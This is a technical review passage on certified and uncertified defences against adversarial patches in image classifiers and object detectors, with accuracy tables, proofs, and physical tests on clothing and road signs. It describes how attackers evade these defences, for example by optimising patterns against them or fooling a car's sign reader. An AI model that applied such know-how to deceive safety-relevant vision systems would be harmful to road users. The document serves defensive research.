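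Testing a defence against attacks gives only an upper limit on its accuracy, because a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is a proven lower limit. Chiang and colleagues measured both for the first certified patch defence, which they published in the 2020 paper that broke LGS. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, their small networks labelled 29.1% of pictures correctly under attack and had a certified accuracy of 24.9%, so the best possible attack would leave accuracy between the two. LGS has no proven lower limit, and an attacker who knew about the defence cut its accuracy almost to zero in the same test.

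### Interval bounds for every patch position

The method of Chiang and colleagues, interval bound propagation, works out the range of values that each part of the network could take. For one patch position, every pixel inside the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its value. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and bias b lie between l and u, its outputs lie within

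$$W\,\frac{u + l}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{u - l}{2}$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels. One is under the patch and can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other is outside it and has the value 0.8. The "cat" score is 0.5 times the patch pixel plus 2 times the outside pixel, so it lies between 1.6 and 2.1. The "dog" score is the outside pixel minus 0.4 times the patch pixel, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The lowest "cat" score is higher than the highest "dog" score, so no patch on that pixel can change the answer.

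In a real network, the ranges pass through every layer. The procedure then repeats for each possible patch position, and a 5 by 5 patch has 784 positions in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The picture is certified if the correct label wins this comparison against every other label at every position.

The ranges are usually wider than necessary. If two units both copy the patch pixel, their difference is always 0, but the formula treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow by computing the training loss from the worst-case scores instead of the ordinary ones.

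That training was slow. Covering all positions of a 5 by 5 patch took about 46 GPU-hours for small networks on CIFAR-10 and gave 22.0% certified accuracy. Using ten random positions at each step took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%. This made it practical for Chiang and colleagues to train a larger network, which reached 30.3%. Training that network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. Its clean accuracy was only 47.8%, compared with around 89% for the same design without certified training. They thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

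### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, avoided interval bounds by limiting how much of the evidence a patch can affect. Their classifier makes a separate prediction from each narrow strip of the picture, with the rest hidden, and a vote among these predictions decides the label.

Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide and the strips are 4 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips. If the clean picture gets 25 votes for "dog" and 7 for "cat", an attacker who switches eight votes narrows the result to 17 to 15, and "dog" still wins. If the vote starts at 24 to 8, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no certificate. In general, for a patch of width p and strips of width s, a certificate requires the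 winner to lead by more than 2(p + s − 1) votes.

Here, "smoothing" means combining the classifier's answers on many partial views of the image. The method leaves the visible pixels unchanged, whereas LGS uses image gradients to find and darken high-contrast pixels. Earlier methods of this family sampled the views at random, so they could give only a high-confidence guarantee. Levine and Feizi used a fixed set of views, which makes the certificate certain, and called the method "derandomised".

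Against a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, they reported up to 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, a large improvement on interval bounds. On ImageNet, however, strips often show too little to identify one of 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy there was 44.4%, and certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the picture was 14.0%. Later versions replaced the network with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of small blocks. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this improved certified accuracy and reduced computation.

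### Why agreement over pairs of masks is a proof

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers one part of the picture at a time with a blank square, leaving most of the picture visible. At least one of the squares is certain to hide the whole patch. The defence works with any classifier.

For a picture n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k mask positions per axis, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

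$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the distance is 193 / 6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, the last one moved back to fit the edge. A 32-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second. Two axes give 36 masks, which form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 different pairs.

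PatchCleanser then labels a picture as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add each of the masks in turn and classify again. If every answer matches that mask's original answer, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

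To certify a clean picture, the defender checks that the classifier gives the correct label under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of masks, which takes 666 predictions. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, get the same count with their own set of 36 masks.

Suppose a picture of a dog passes this check, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask, say M, hides the patch completely, and under M the attacked picture is identical to the clean one. There are three ways the defence could return a wrong label, and none of them can happen:

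- All 36 masks might agree on "cat". But under M, the answer is "dog".
- A mask that doesn't hide the patch might answer "cat" and pass the second round. But the second round also adds M, which leaves a clean picture under two masks, and the defender has already checked that the answer there is "dog".
- "Cat" might be the most common answer and win by default. But then M is in the minority, so it gets a second round. All its answers are "dog", and the defence returns "dog" before it reaches the default.

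The proof holds whatever the patch contains, so testing particular attacks can't weaken it. If a picture fails the check, the proof doesn't work for it, but the picture isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### Accuracy and running cost

With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, where the undefended network reached 84.8%, and certified 62.1% of pictures against a 32-pixel patch. It took 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 4,740 for derandomised smoothing. Using fewer masks is faster, but each must be bigger. Four masks would each be 128 pixels wide and hide about a third of the picture. PatchCleanser's fastest setting took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3% of pictures.

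PatchGuard, an earlier defence by Xiang's group, uses a network whose features each depend on only a small part of the image. It takes 44 milliseconds but has much lower accuracy.

Later masking defences include PatchCURE, which was designed to need less computation, and MSGreedyCutout, which trains the classifier to cope better with hidden regions. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCURE alongside their own method. The table gives results on ImageNet for patches 32 pixels wide, or 2% of the image area. The results come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

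| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| Smoothing with a vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | – |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | – |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
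| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | – |
| CertMask (claimed) | 84.5% | 75.5% | – |

The highest figure, 75.5%, is from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six different ones hide any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The published theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote picks the correct label. Suppose the image shows a dog. The six masks that hide the patch give "dog", one other mask also gives "dog", and all the rest give "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, so CertMask returns the most common label, "cat". The theorems don't rule out an attacker arranging this, so 75.5% shouldn't count as a proven lower limit until someone closes this gap in the proof.

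The claim that CertMask is faster is also doubtful at these settings. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But with masks of 48 pixels and sixfold coverage, CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 predictions. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

Apart from CertMask, the best certified accuracy in the table is about 65%. An attacker might therefore still be able to change the answer on about a third of ImageNet pictures, although the classifier gets some of those wrong even without an attack.

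### Road signs with a hidden centre

All the masking defences depend on a classifier being able to recognise an object with part of it hidden. Road signs are a hard case, because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the number. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the area. With ordinary training, it certified 1.7% of pictures on a small network and 4.8% on ResNet-50. On the small network, masks at the border led to error rates of about 3%, while the four in the centre led to rates of 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures on that network.

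They then trained the same networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. For ResNet-50, clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Xiang and colleagues normally train their classifiers on images with random squares hidden, and the comparison networks had no such training. Still, the test shows that a certificate rate measured on ImageNet may not carry over to another task.

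### The picture in front of the camera

A certified accuracy of 62% is measured on clean pictures with known labels. Someone who receives a new picture doesn't know whether it contains a patch, and Zhou and colleagues prove that existing masking defences can't certify a picture if a patch has changed the classifier's answer. Suppose a patch changes the answer from "dog" to "toaster". Masking the patch restores "dog", so the answers don't all agree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return "dog", but without a proof for that picture.

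MRCert can issue such a proof, but it has to check up to four masks at once. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of them, and PatchCURE did so for none. But PatchCURE returned the correct label more often overall, in 62.2% of cases compared with 49.0% for MRCert. MRCert's certificate guarantees only that the label is the one the clean picture would have received, and that label may be wrong.

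### Does the guarantee hold for a printed patch?

Dull ink, creases, glare and shadows on a printed patch can make it harder to attack with, but the proof already covers them because it allows any pixel values inside the patch.

The main difficulty is patch size, because the proof's size limit is in pixels and a patch covers more pixels as the camera approaches. Suppose a patch is 16 pixels wide in the model's input from 4 metres away. At 2 metres it is 32 pixels wide, the largest size the masks in the example can handle. At 1.6 metres it is 40 pixels wide, and a single mask can hide it at only 150 of its 185 possible positions along each axis, or about 66% of positions in the picture. An attacker can choose one of the remaining positions, where the attack may still fail but the proof no longer applies.

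The defender can plan for bigger patches, since masks that hide a large patch also hide a small one. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel ones, with clean accuracy still above 80%. PatchGuard is more sensitive to a wrong estimate of patch size, and *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantee "brittle" because it disappears for patches even slightly larger than planned.

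If the system crops each road sign before classifying it, a 10-inch sticker on a 30-inch sign takes up a third of the crop's width at any distance, or about 75 pixels out of 224. The patches Saxena and colleagues tested would be less than 5 inches wide on such a sign.

The shape of the patch also matters. A certificate against a square covers any shape that fits inside it. Turning a distant flat patch away from the camera usually makes it narrower, so it still fits. Rotating it in the image plane can stop it fitting, since a 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees needs a square of about 45 pixels to contain it. A long, thin strip may not fit even if its area is small. Xiang and colleagues designed six mask shapes that together cover every upright rectangle of up to 1% of the image area. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2%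 against a 1% square.

A proof against one patch doesn't cover two. To hide both, the defender needs pairs of masks in each round, and so has to check combinations of up to four masks to certify a picture. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations, about 100 times as many as for one patch. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of pictures against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE couldn't certify any picture against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

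The proofs also assume that the pixels outside the patch don't change. A bright sticker can make the camera lower the exposure of the whole frame, and compression and resizing mix the patch's colours into the pixels around it. Slightly larger masks would cover the mixed pixels but wouldn't correct a change in exposure. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches and left tests with physical stickers to future work.

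## 2021 to 2026: finding and removing the patch

LGS has no proof of robustness, but it needs much less computation than PatchCleanser because it estimates where the patch is instead of covering every part of the picture in turn. Many later defences also locate the patch and then suppress it, but they use cues other than sharp contrast. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the reason with a picture containing a natural-looking patch, where LGS removed the edges of objects and left the patch in place.

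Most of the newer methods protect object detectors. Detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, so a small patch can disturb the bounding boxes of objects some distance away, and removing the patch can restore those boxes.

### Training a network to find patches

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues) trains a second network, on pictures with and without patches, to estimate the probability that each pixel is unaltered. PatchZero treats pixels with a probability below 0.5 as part of a patch, widens the marked region by a few pixels and fills it with the dataset's average colour. The classifier or detector that receives the result needs no retraining.

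An attacker can try to fool this second network too. The cut-off at 0.5 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker uses BPDA to replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. Its slope shows which pixels are close to passing as clean. Xu and colleagues trained the patch finder against this attack in two stages, because an untrained finder produces nearly random gradients that would mislead the attack. They started with patches computed against the classifier alone. Once the finder could detect those, they computed new BPDA patches against its latest version at every training step.

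On ImageNet, patches covering 2% of the picture cut accuracy to 14.35% without a defence. PatchZero raised it to 75.60% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 55.46% when the attacker used BPDA. Filling in the patch at its true location would have given 81.42%, so most of the remaining loss came from imperfect detection. PatchCleanser scored 64.30%, but only when the attacker ignored it. Processing all 50,000 pictures took 8 minutes with the classifier alone, 12 with PatchZero and 758 with PatchCleanser.

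PatchZero sometimes missed a patch that resembled the background, and it could fail even when it missed only a few pixels. In a test on aerial and satellite images, it found 98.8% of the altered pixels under BPDA, but Xu and colleagues observed that the rest, mostly at the patch's border, could still affect accuracy.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses the patch's shape to recover pixels that a network missed in its initial mask of the patch. Suppose the defender knows that the patch is a 10 by 10 pixel square. The method covers every square of that size that differs from the initial mask by at most a set share of the patch's area, say 20 pixels. If the network misses 15 pixels of the patch and marks nothing outside it, the true square differs from the initial mask by 15 pixels, so the final mask is certain to cover the whole patch. If an attacker makes the network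 miss 60 pixels, the guarantee no longer applies. When the size is unknown, the defender supplies a list of possible sizes and the method combines the resulting masks.

Segment and Complete raised mean average precision from 14.4% to 45.0% against patches of 100 by 100 pixels on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Performance on images without patches stayed at 49.0%. On the *APRICOT* photographs of printed patches, it cut targeted attack success from 7.97% to 2.17%.

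### Entropy instead of contrast

Jedi, a defence from 2023, looks for regions with high entropy, meaning a wide and even spread of pixel values. The entropy of a window is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where p_v is the share of its pixels that have the value v. A black-and-white checkerboard has the strongest possible image gradients but an entropy of only 1 bit, since each pixel has one of two values. A smooth ramp through 16 equally common grey levels has weak image gradients and an entropy of 4 bits. Jedi might therefore flag a smooth patch that LGS would leave alone, and miss a harsh one that LGS would darken.

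*SpaNN* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Compute the entropy around each point to make a heat map.
2. Choose a threshold using this map and statistics from clean pictures, and discard everything below it.
3. Pass the rest through an autoencoder, a network trained to complete the shape of a partly detected patch.
4. Discard the weak parts of its output, and fill in the remaining region from its surroundings.

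*SpaNN* also turns Jedi into an alarm, which reports an attack if the repair changes the label.

According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks. Jing and colleagues object that Jedi's threshold depends on knowing the typical entropy of clean images and patches, and that its autoencoder depends on its training data. A busy background, such as a hedge, also has high entropy, so Jedi, like LGS, can mistake it for a patch.

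### Comparing a region with its surroundings

PAD, the method of Jing and colleagues, needs no training on patches. It assumes that a patch has little to do with the scene around it, and measures this with mutual information, which is how much the pixels in one window reveal about those in the next:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of positions where the first window has value a and the second has b. Suppose two windows are each half black and half white. If black always lines up with black, the two matching pairs each have a share of ½ and contribute ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. If the windows are unrelated, all four pairs have a share of ¼ and the total is 0. PAD averages the result over the windows above, below, left and right.

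The published formulas don't quite match this explanation, which implies that the patch should have the lowest mutual information. They use the average mutual information as the heat value and keep the hottest areas. The code may reverse the map, or the measure may behave differently in small windows with many brightness levels. If the 64 pixels in each of two 8 by 8 windows all have different values, every pair of values occurs once and the formula gives 6 bits, even if the windows are unrelated. In that case PAD would partly be measuring entropy, as Jedi does.

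PAD's other cue is compression. JPEG rounds frequency strengths, and rounding them again with the same step changes very little. If the photograph was saved with steps of 20, a strength of 40 stays at 40 when PAD compresses it again with those steps, while a strength of 47 in a patch pasted in later drops to 40. PAD tries several quality settings and maps how much each pixel changes. This cue should be weaker for a printed patch, because the camera compresses the patch and its surroundings together. However, Jing and colleagues argue that the two can also differ in image quality because they have different origins.

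PAD rescales the two maps, adds them with chosen weights and keeps the areas with the highest values. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines regions in a picture, then supplies exact boundaries. Each region's score is the fraction of its pixels that lie in those high-value areas, so a region with 700 such pixels out of 1,000 scores 0.7. PAD paints every region above a set score black.

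### Looking for contrast at several scales

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) returns to contrast but measures it at several scales. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use the Haar wavelet transform. For a block of two by two grey pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it computes

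$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

and ASD combines these as the square root of the sum of their squares. It then replaces each block with ½(a+b+c+d) and repeats the calculation on the smaller picture. The threshold starts at 0.17 and doubles at each level, because the values grow by the same factor.

In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, every block has a detail strength of 1 at the first level, so ASD detects the pattern immediately. With vertical stripes two pixels wide that line up with the blocks, each block is uniform, so its detail strength at the first level is 0. At the second level, a block contains 2 and 0 side by side, so its strength is 2, well above the threshold of 0.34.

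ASD averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and blurs the areas above the threshold at any level. Using more levels detects broader patterns but can also blur the outline of a small or distant person, so ASD runs the detector on four versions of the picture, using zero to three levels, and merges the resulting boxes.

An attacker can avoid ASD by lowering the patch's contrast, so Zhang and colleagues add a detector trained on faint noise over the whole picture, a form of adversarial training. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the detail at level i changes by at most 2ⁱε. But they rely on the reverse, that a pattern with little detail must involve only small changes, which doesn't follow. Repainting a white shirt plain black changes every pixel of the shirt by 1 and adds no detail except at its edge. A plain black shirt probably isn't an effective attack, but the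 proof doesn't rule out attacks that use broad areas of colour.

*PatchBlock* (2026) proposes a lightweight defence for small embedded devices. Another defence, concept-based masking, works inside the network by suppressing the learned concepts that most influence its prediction.

### Eleven defences against the same patches

Researchers had tested these defences on different patches, detectors and images, which made the results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) re-tested 11 of the defences, including LGS. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they pasted onto photographs to make 94,000 images. They measured average precision in detecting people, attack success rate, time per image and how well each defence's mask matched the patch.

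The table shows the nine defences that have no proof. "Average" is over all the patches that hide people, and "worst case" is the lowest result for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | Cue or method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | Mutual information and compression | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94% | 46.93% |
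| LGS | Image gradient | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| Segment and Complete | Trained segmenter | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.85% | 18.96% |
| Zmask | Overactive features | 56.71% | 6.43% |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.23% | 11.98% |

LGS came fourth, ahead of five defences published years later. The attackers had full access to the detectors but did not account for the defences, and LGS had also done well under that condition in 2018. Their objective included a total variation penalty, which made the patches smoother. On average, this smoothing evidently wasn't enough for the patches to evade LGS, although some did much better than the average.

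Zheng and colleagues also found that locating the patch accurately doesn't guarantee good protection. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. They therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds the attacked object. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

Defences trained on patches depended heavily on which patches they had seen. After retraining on the new dataset, Segment and Complete's average precision against a patch type missing from that dataset rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Adyolo's average precision against the same patch type rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

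Natural-looking patches seemed especially hard to defend against, since most defences raised average precision by only a few points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the patches' different overall distribution, rather than to weaker high frequencies. The gains may also have been small partly because there was much less precision to restore. Without any defence, average precision was 73.48% under one natural-looking attack and 36.57% under an ordinary one. NutNet raised these figures to 80.5% and 68.03% respectively.

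The benchmark included 540 photographs of 30 types of printed patch, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles up to 90 degrees either way and under five light levels. Attacks weakened with distance and brighter light, and defences performed worst within about 30 degrees of head-on. LGS removed the patch in the published examples. PAD performed worse than many other methods because it often misidentified people as patches.

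In the adaptive tests, attackers easily bypassed Segment and Complete, and Zheng and colleagues report that they could also bypass LGS by adding smoothness to the patch's objective. PAD was the most resistant. Jedi and Zmask also did relatively well, supposedly because high entropy and overactive features help a patch work, so suppressing them weakens the attack.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the robustness of PAD and DIFFender to complex or random steps that make useful gradients hard to compute. This is a reason for caution, because Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had seemed strong for the same reason. PAD may be robust, or the attack may have failed only because it lacked useful gradients through SAM.

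### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, suspected that these defences worked only because researchers had kept the patches small. They tested this on the defence by Yu and colleagues that clips unusually large feature vectors. At the usual patch size, the defence kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37.30% for an undefended detector. A patch 1.5 times as wide and computed against the defence eliminated this benefit.

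Carrying a much bigger board would look odd, so the researchers covered the whole body with printed clothes. They put a texture on a three-dimensional model of a person and rendered it from many angles against photographed backgrounds. They then used the gradient of the loss to update the texture, with a total variation penalty to keep the pattern fairly smooth. At each step they shifted the texture slightly to allow for errors in tailoring and differences in body shape.

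They optimised the final texture jointly against three versions of Faster R-CNN: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training and one with feature clipping. They printed it on fabric and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the clothes while turning in a circle in front of a camera. The attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector produced no box around the person that was both confident and accurate enough.

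| Defence | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD (entropy and image gradients) | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF (trained defensive frame) | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE (locates and clips unusual features) | 92.19% | 94.53% |
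| Segment and Complete | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Feature clipping | 95.31% | 98.44% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was measured on 128 frames of two people. That sample is large enough to show that the defences failed, but small differences between them mean little. The rates for Segment and Complete and for NAPGuard are exactly the same as for the undefended detector, probably because these defences rarely found anything to remove.

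LGS helped considerably against clothes designed without considering any defence. It failed in more than four out of five frames against the final set, even though those clothes had not been optimised against LGS. Another set, optimised only against the detector with adversarial training, succeeded in 78.91% of frames with LGS and 67.97% without it. The darkening may have removed details that the detector needed to recognise the person.

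The final clothes were designed without knowledge of seven of the nine defences, so an attack computed directly against each one might do better still. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the pattern, which gives the attacker more to optimise. The results at different viewing angles fit this explanation. Every defence failed in over 80% of frames from the front, and most did best when the person stood sideways and less of the fabric was visible. LGS also did better at distances beyond about 6 metres.

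### Does a whole garment still count as a patch?

Clothes still count as a patch, since their pattern stays within one region of the picture. Suppose a person fills a 100 by 250 pixel box in a 416 by 416 pixel picture, and clothes cover two thirds of the box. The clothes then take up about 10% of the picture, the same share as the large toaster patch.

The clothes, however, cover 67% of the person's box, while a patch of the usual size, with sides a fifth of the box's diagonal, would be 54 pixels wide and cover 12%. A defence that finds an ordinary patch can black it out and leave most of the person visible. If it blacks out a shirt and trousers, only the head, hands and feet remain, so the detector may still miss the person even if the mask is perfect. Masking defences with proofs have the same problem.

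ASD blurs the pattern instead of painting it black, which might keep more of the person's outline. Its developers tested it on clothes as well as patches.

### When the attacker includes the defence

Three of the researchers who developed ASD had also worked on the clothes study. For ASD, they computed a new attack against each defence, using four methods. One makes the ordinary patch of Thys and colleagues and another a patch that deforms with a T-shirt. The other two cover all the clothes, either with a repeating pattern or with camouflage in four colours. The table gives average precision on people with an ordinary Faster R-CNN:

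| Defence | Patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99% | 8.93% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| FD-JPEG (compression) | 30.84% | 6.66% | 0.15% | 0.38% |
| IDBD | 42.99% | 8.28% | 2.13% | 0.34% |
| LGS | 24.76% | 3.51% | 3.91% | 4.25% |
| APE | 47.96% | 25.38% | 0.80% | 0.26% |
| NAPGuard | 47.00% | 10.86% | 2.17% | 0.43% |
| Segment and Complete | 57.72% | 35.53% | 0.25% | 0.67% |
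| Jedi | 64.40% | 27.36% | 2.30% | 0.70% |
| ASD | 58.78% | 60.16% | 15.86% | 4.71% |

Average precision under both patch attacks was lower with LGS than with no defence. LGS had come fourth in the benchmark, where attackers did not take it into account. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the attacker's knowledge of the defence is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

The comparison between defences isn't entirely fair to LGS. Zhang and colleagues differentiated LGS directly but attacked Jedi, Segment and Complete, and IDBD with the identity function. Xu and colleagues consider the identity function weaker than a sigmoid against defences that produce a mask, so a better attack might lower the scores of those three defences. The ASD team also wrote their own version of LGS because they couldn't find official code.

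ASD alone kept only 4.71% against the camouflage, so it failed almost as badly as the rest. Adding adversarial training changed the picture:

| Defence, with adversarial training | Patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| Segment and Complete | 55.46% | 9.01% | 26.05% | 40.98% |
| Jedi | 72.04% | 30.17% | 28.59% | 40.65% |
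| LGS | 63.27% | 35.41% | 44.63% | 44.10% |
| NAPGuard | 82.13% | 36.84% | 27.57% | 41.31% |
| ASD | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

LGS now averages 46.9% over the four attacks, almost the same as NAPGuard, the best of the older methods. In 2018, Naseer and colleagues recommended pairing LGS with a network trained on adversarial examples, and this result supports that advice. A low-contrast pattern can pass the filter but has less effect on a detector trained this way.

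ASD with adversarial training averages 68.7%, the best result in these tests. It is weaker on other detectors. Against camouflage, it fell to 31.77% on FCOS, and on YOLOv8 it scored 53.07%, compared with 60.42% for LGS with the same training. Its developers tried three attacks designed for ASD, but only with the ordinary patch, so a better attack could lower the figures for the other patterns.

The physical test was much easier. Zhang and colleagues used existing videos of people in clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. ASD with adversarial training scored 100% on both types of clothes, but adversarial training alone scored 99.01% and 100%. LGS without adversarial training scored 98.83% on the camouflage and 0.44% on the repeating pattern. The success of LGS can therefore depend almost entirely on the pattern a person wears, even when the attacker knows nothing about LGS.

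### What a defender gains anyway

Most of these defences can go in front of an existing model without retraining it, which matters to an organisation that bought its detector from someone else. Several are fast. On one graphics card, Faster R-CNN took 22.5 milliseconds per picture, the simplest version of ASD took 23.3 and the full version took 56.8. Most barely reduce accuracy on clean pictures. In the ASD tests, LGS lowered average precision on clean pictures from 96.21% to 95.93%.

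Uncertified defences also stop many attacks that weren't designed to get past them. In the benchmark, the best three raised average precision from about 31% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for detectors, which did worse against such attacks. With a single patch and YOLOv3, the certified defences scored about 69%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet and 78.37% for LGS. A company worried mainly about people printing a patch from the internet could reasonably prefer an uncertified defence.

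Combining cues may make a patch defence harder to beat for an attacker who knows how it works. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, combined filters that detect fine detail, saturated mixtures of colour and colours rare in ordinary pictures. In a driving simulator, patches cut mean average precision from 44.67% to 19.33%. The filters restored it to 44.33% when attackers didn't know about them. An attacker who evaded the filters with a grey patch divided by a white cross lowered it only to 38.00%. The method also needed a depth map of the scene, which an ordinary camera doesn't provide.

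But a defender can't assume that keeping the method secret is enough. The clothes defeated seven defences that their designers hadn't optimised them against. Like those designers, attackers may only need to optimise against a few plausible defences and hope the result also works against the one in use.

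## 2019 to 2026: from a fooled model to a fooled car or robot

A car's camera takes many pictures of a road sign as the car approaches, so a sign missed in one frame may be found in the next. Most of the success rates above count frames or single pictures, so they don't measure what the driver would see on the dashboard or whether a robot would drop a cup. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics firm Harman tested a complete system in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They placed altered speed-limit signs around a test track and recorded what a production car reported as it drove past.

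### Printed signs on a test track

The experimenters had no access to the car's model, so they trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and computed patterns against those. They used EOT, drawing 32 new random combinations of perspective, size and brightness at each of 3,000 steps, for a total of 96,000 transformations per pattern. The pattern could cover the whole face of the sign, and its strength was penalised, so it was not strictly an adversarial patch. Another penalty kept the changes grey, which made them look like wear or sun damage.

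Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool an unfamiliar system, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. They therefore showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. They then ran the photographs through a classifier they hadn't used to compute the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views from which it classified the clean sign correctly. The team picked the final set from these by hand and printed it.

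About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and the ones that worked did so on almost every lap. The car drove at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour, in different positions within the lane and over several hours of changing daylight.

The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the television test, as about one candidate in 15 did, though a real attacker could select signs in the same way. The figure also depends on what counted as a success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign if the car reported the attacker's chosen speed limit or if the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response, whereas later studies of hidden signs count this as a success. The experiment covered only one car, and only what its sign reader reported, not how the car steered or braked.

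### Four cars and thirty combinations

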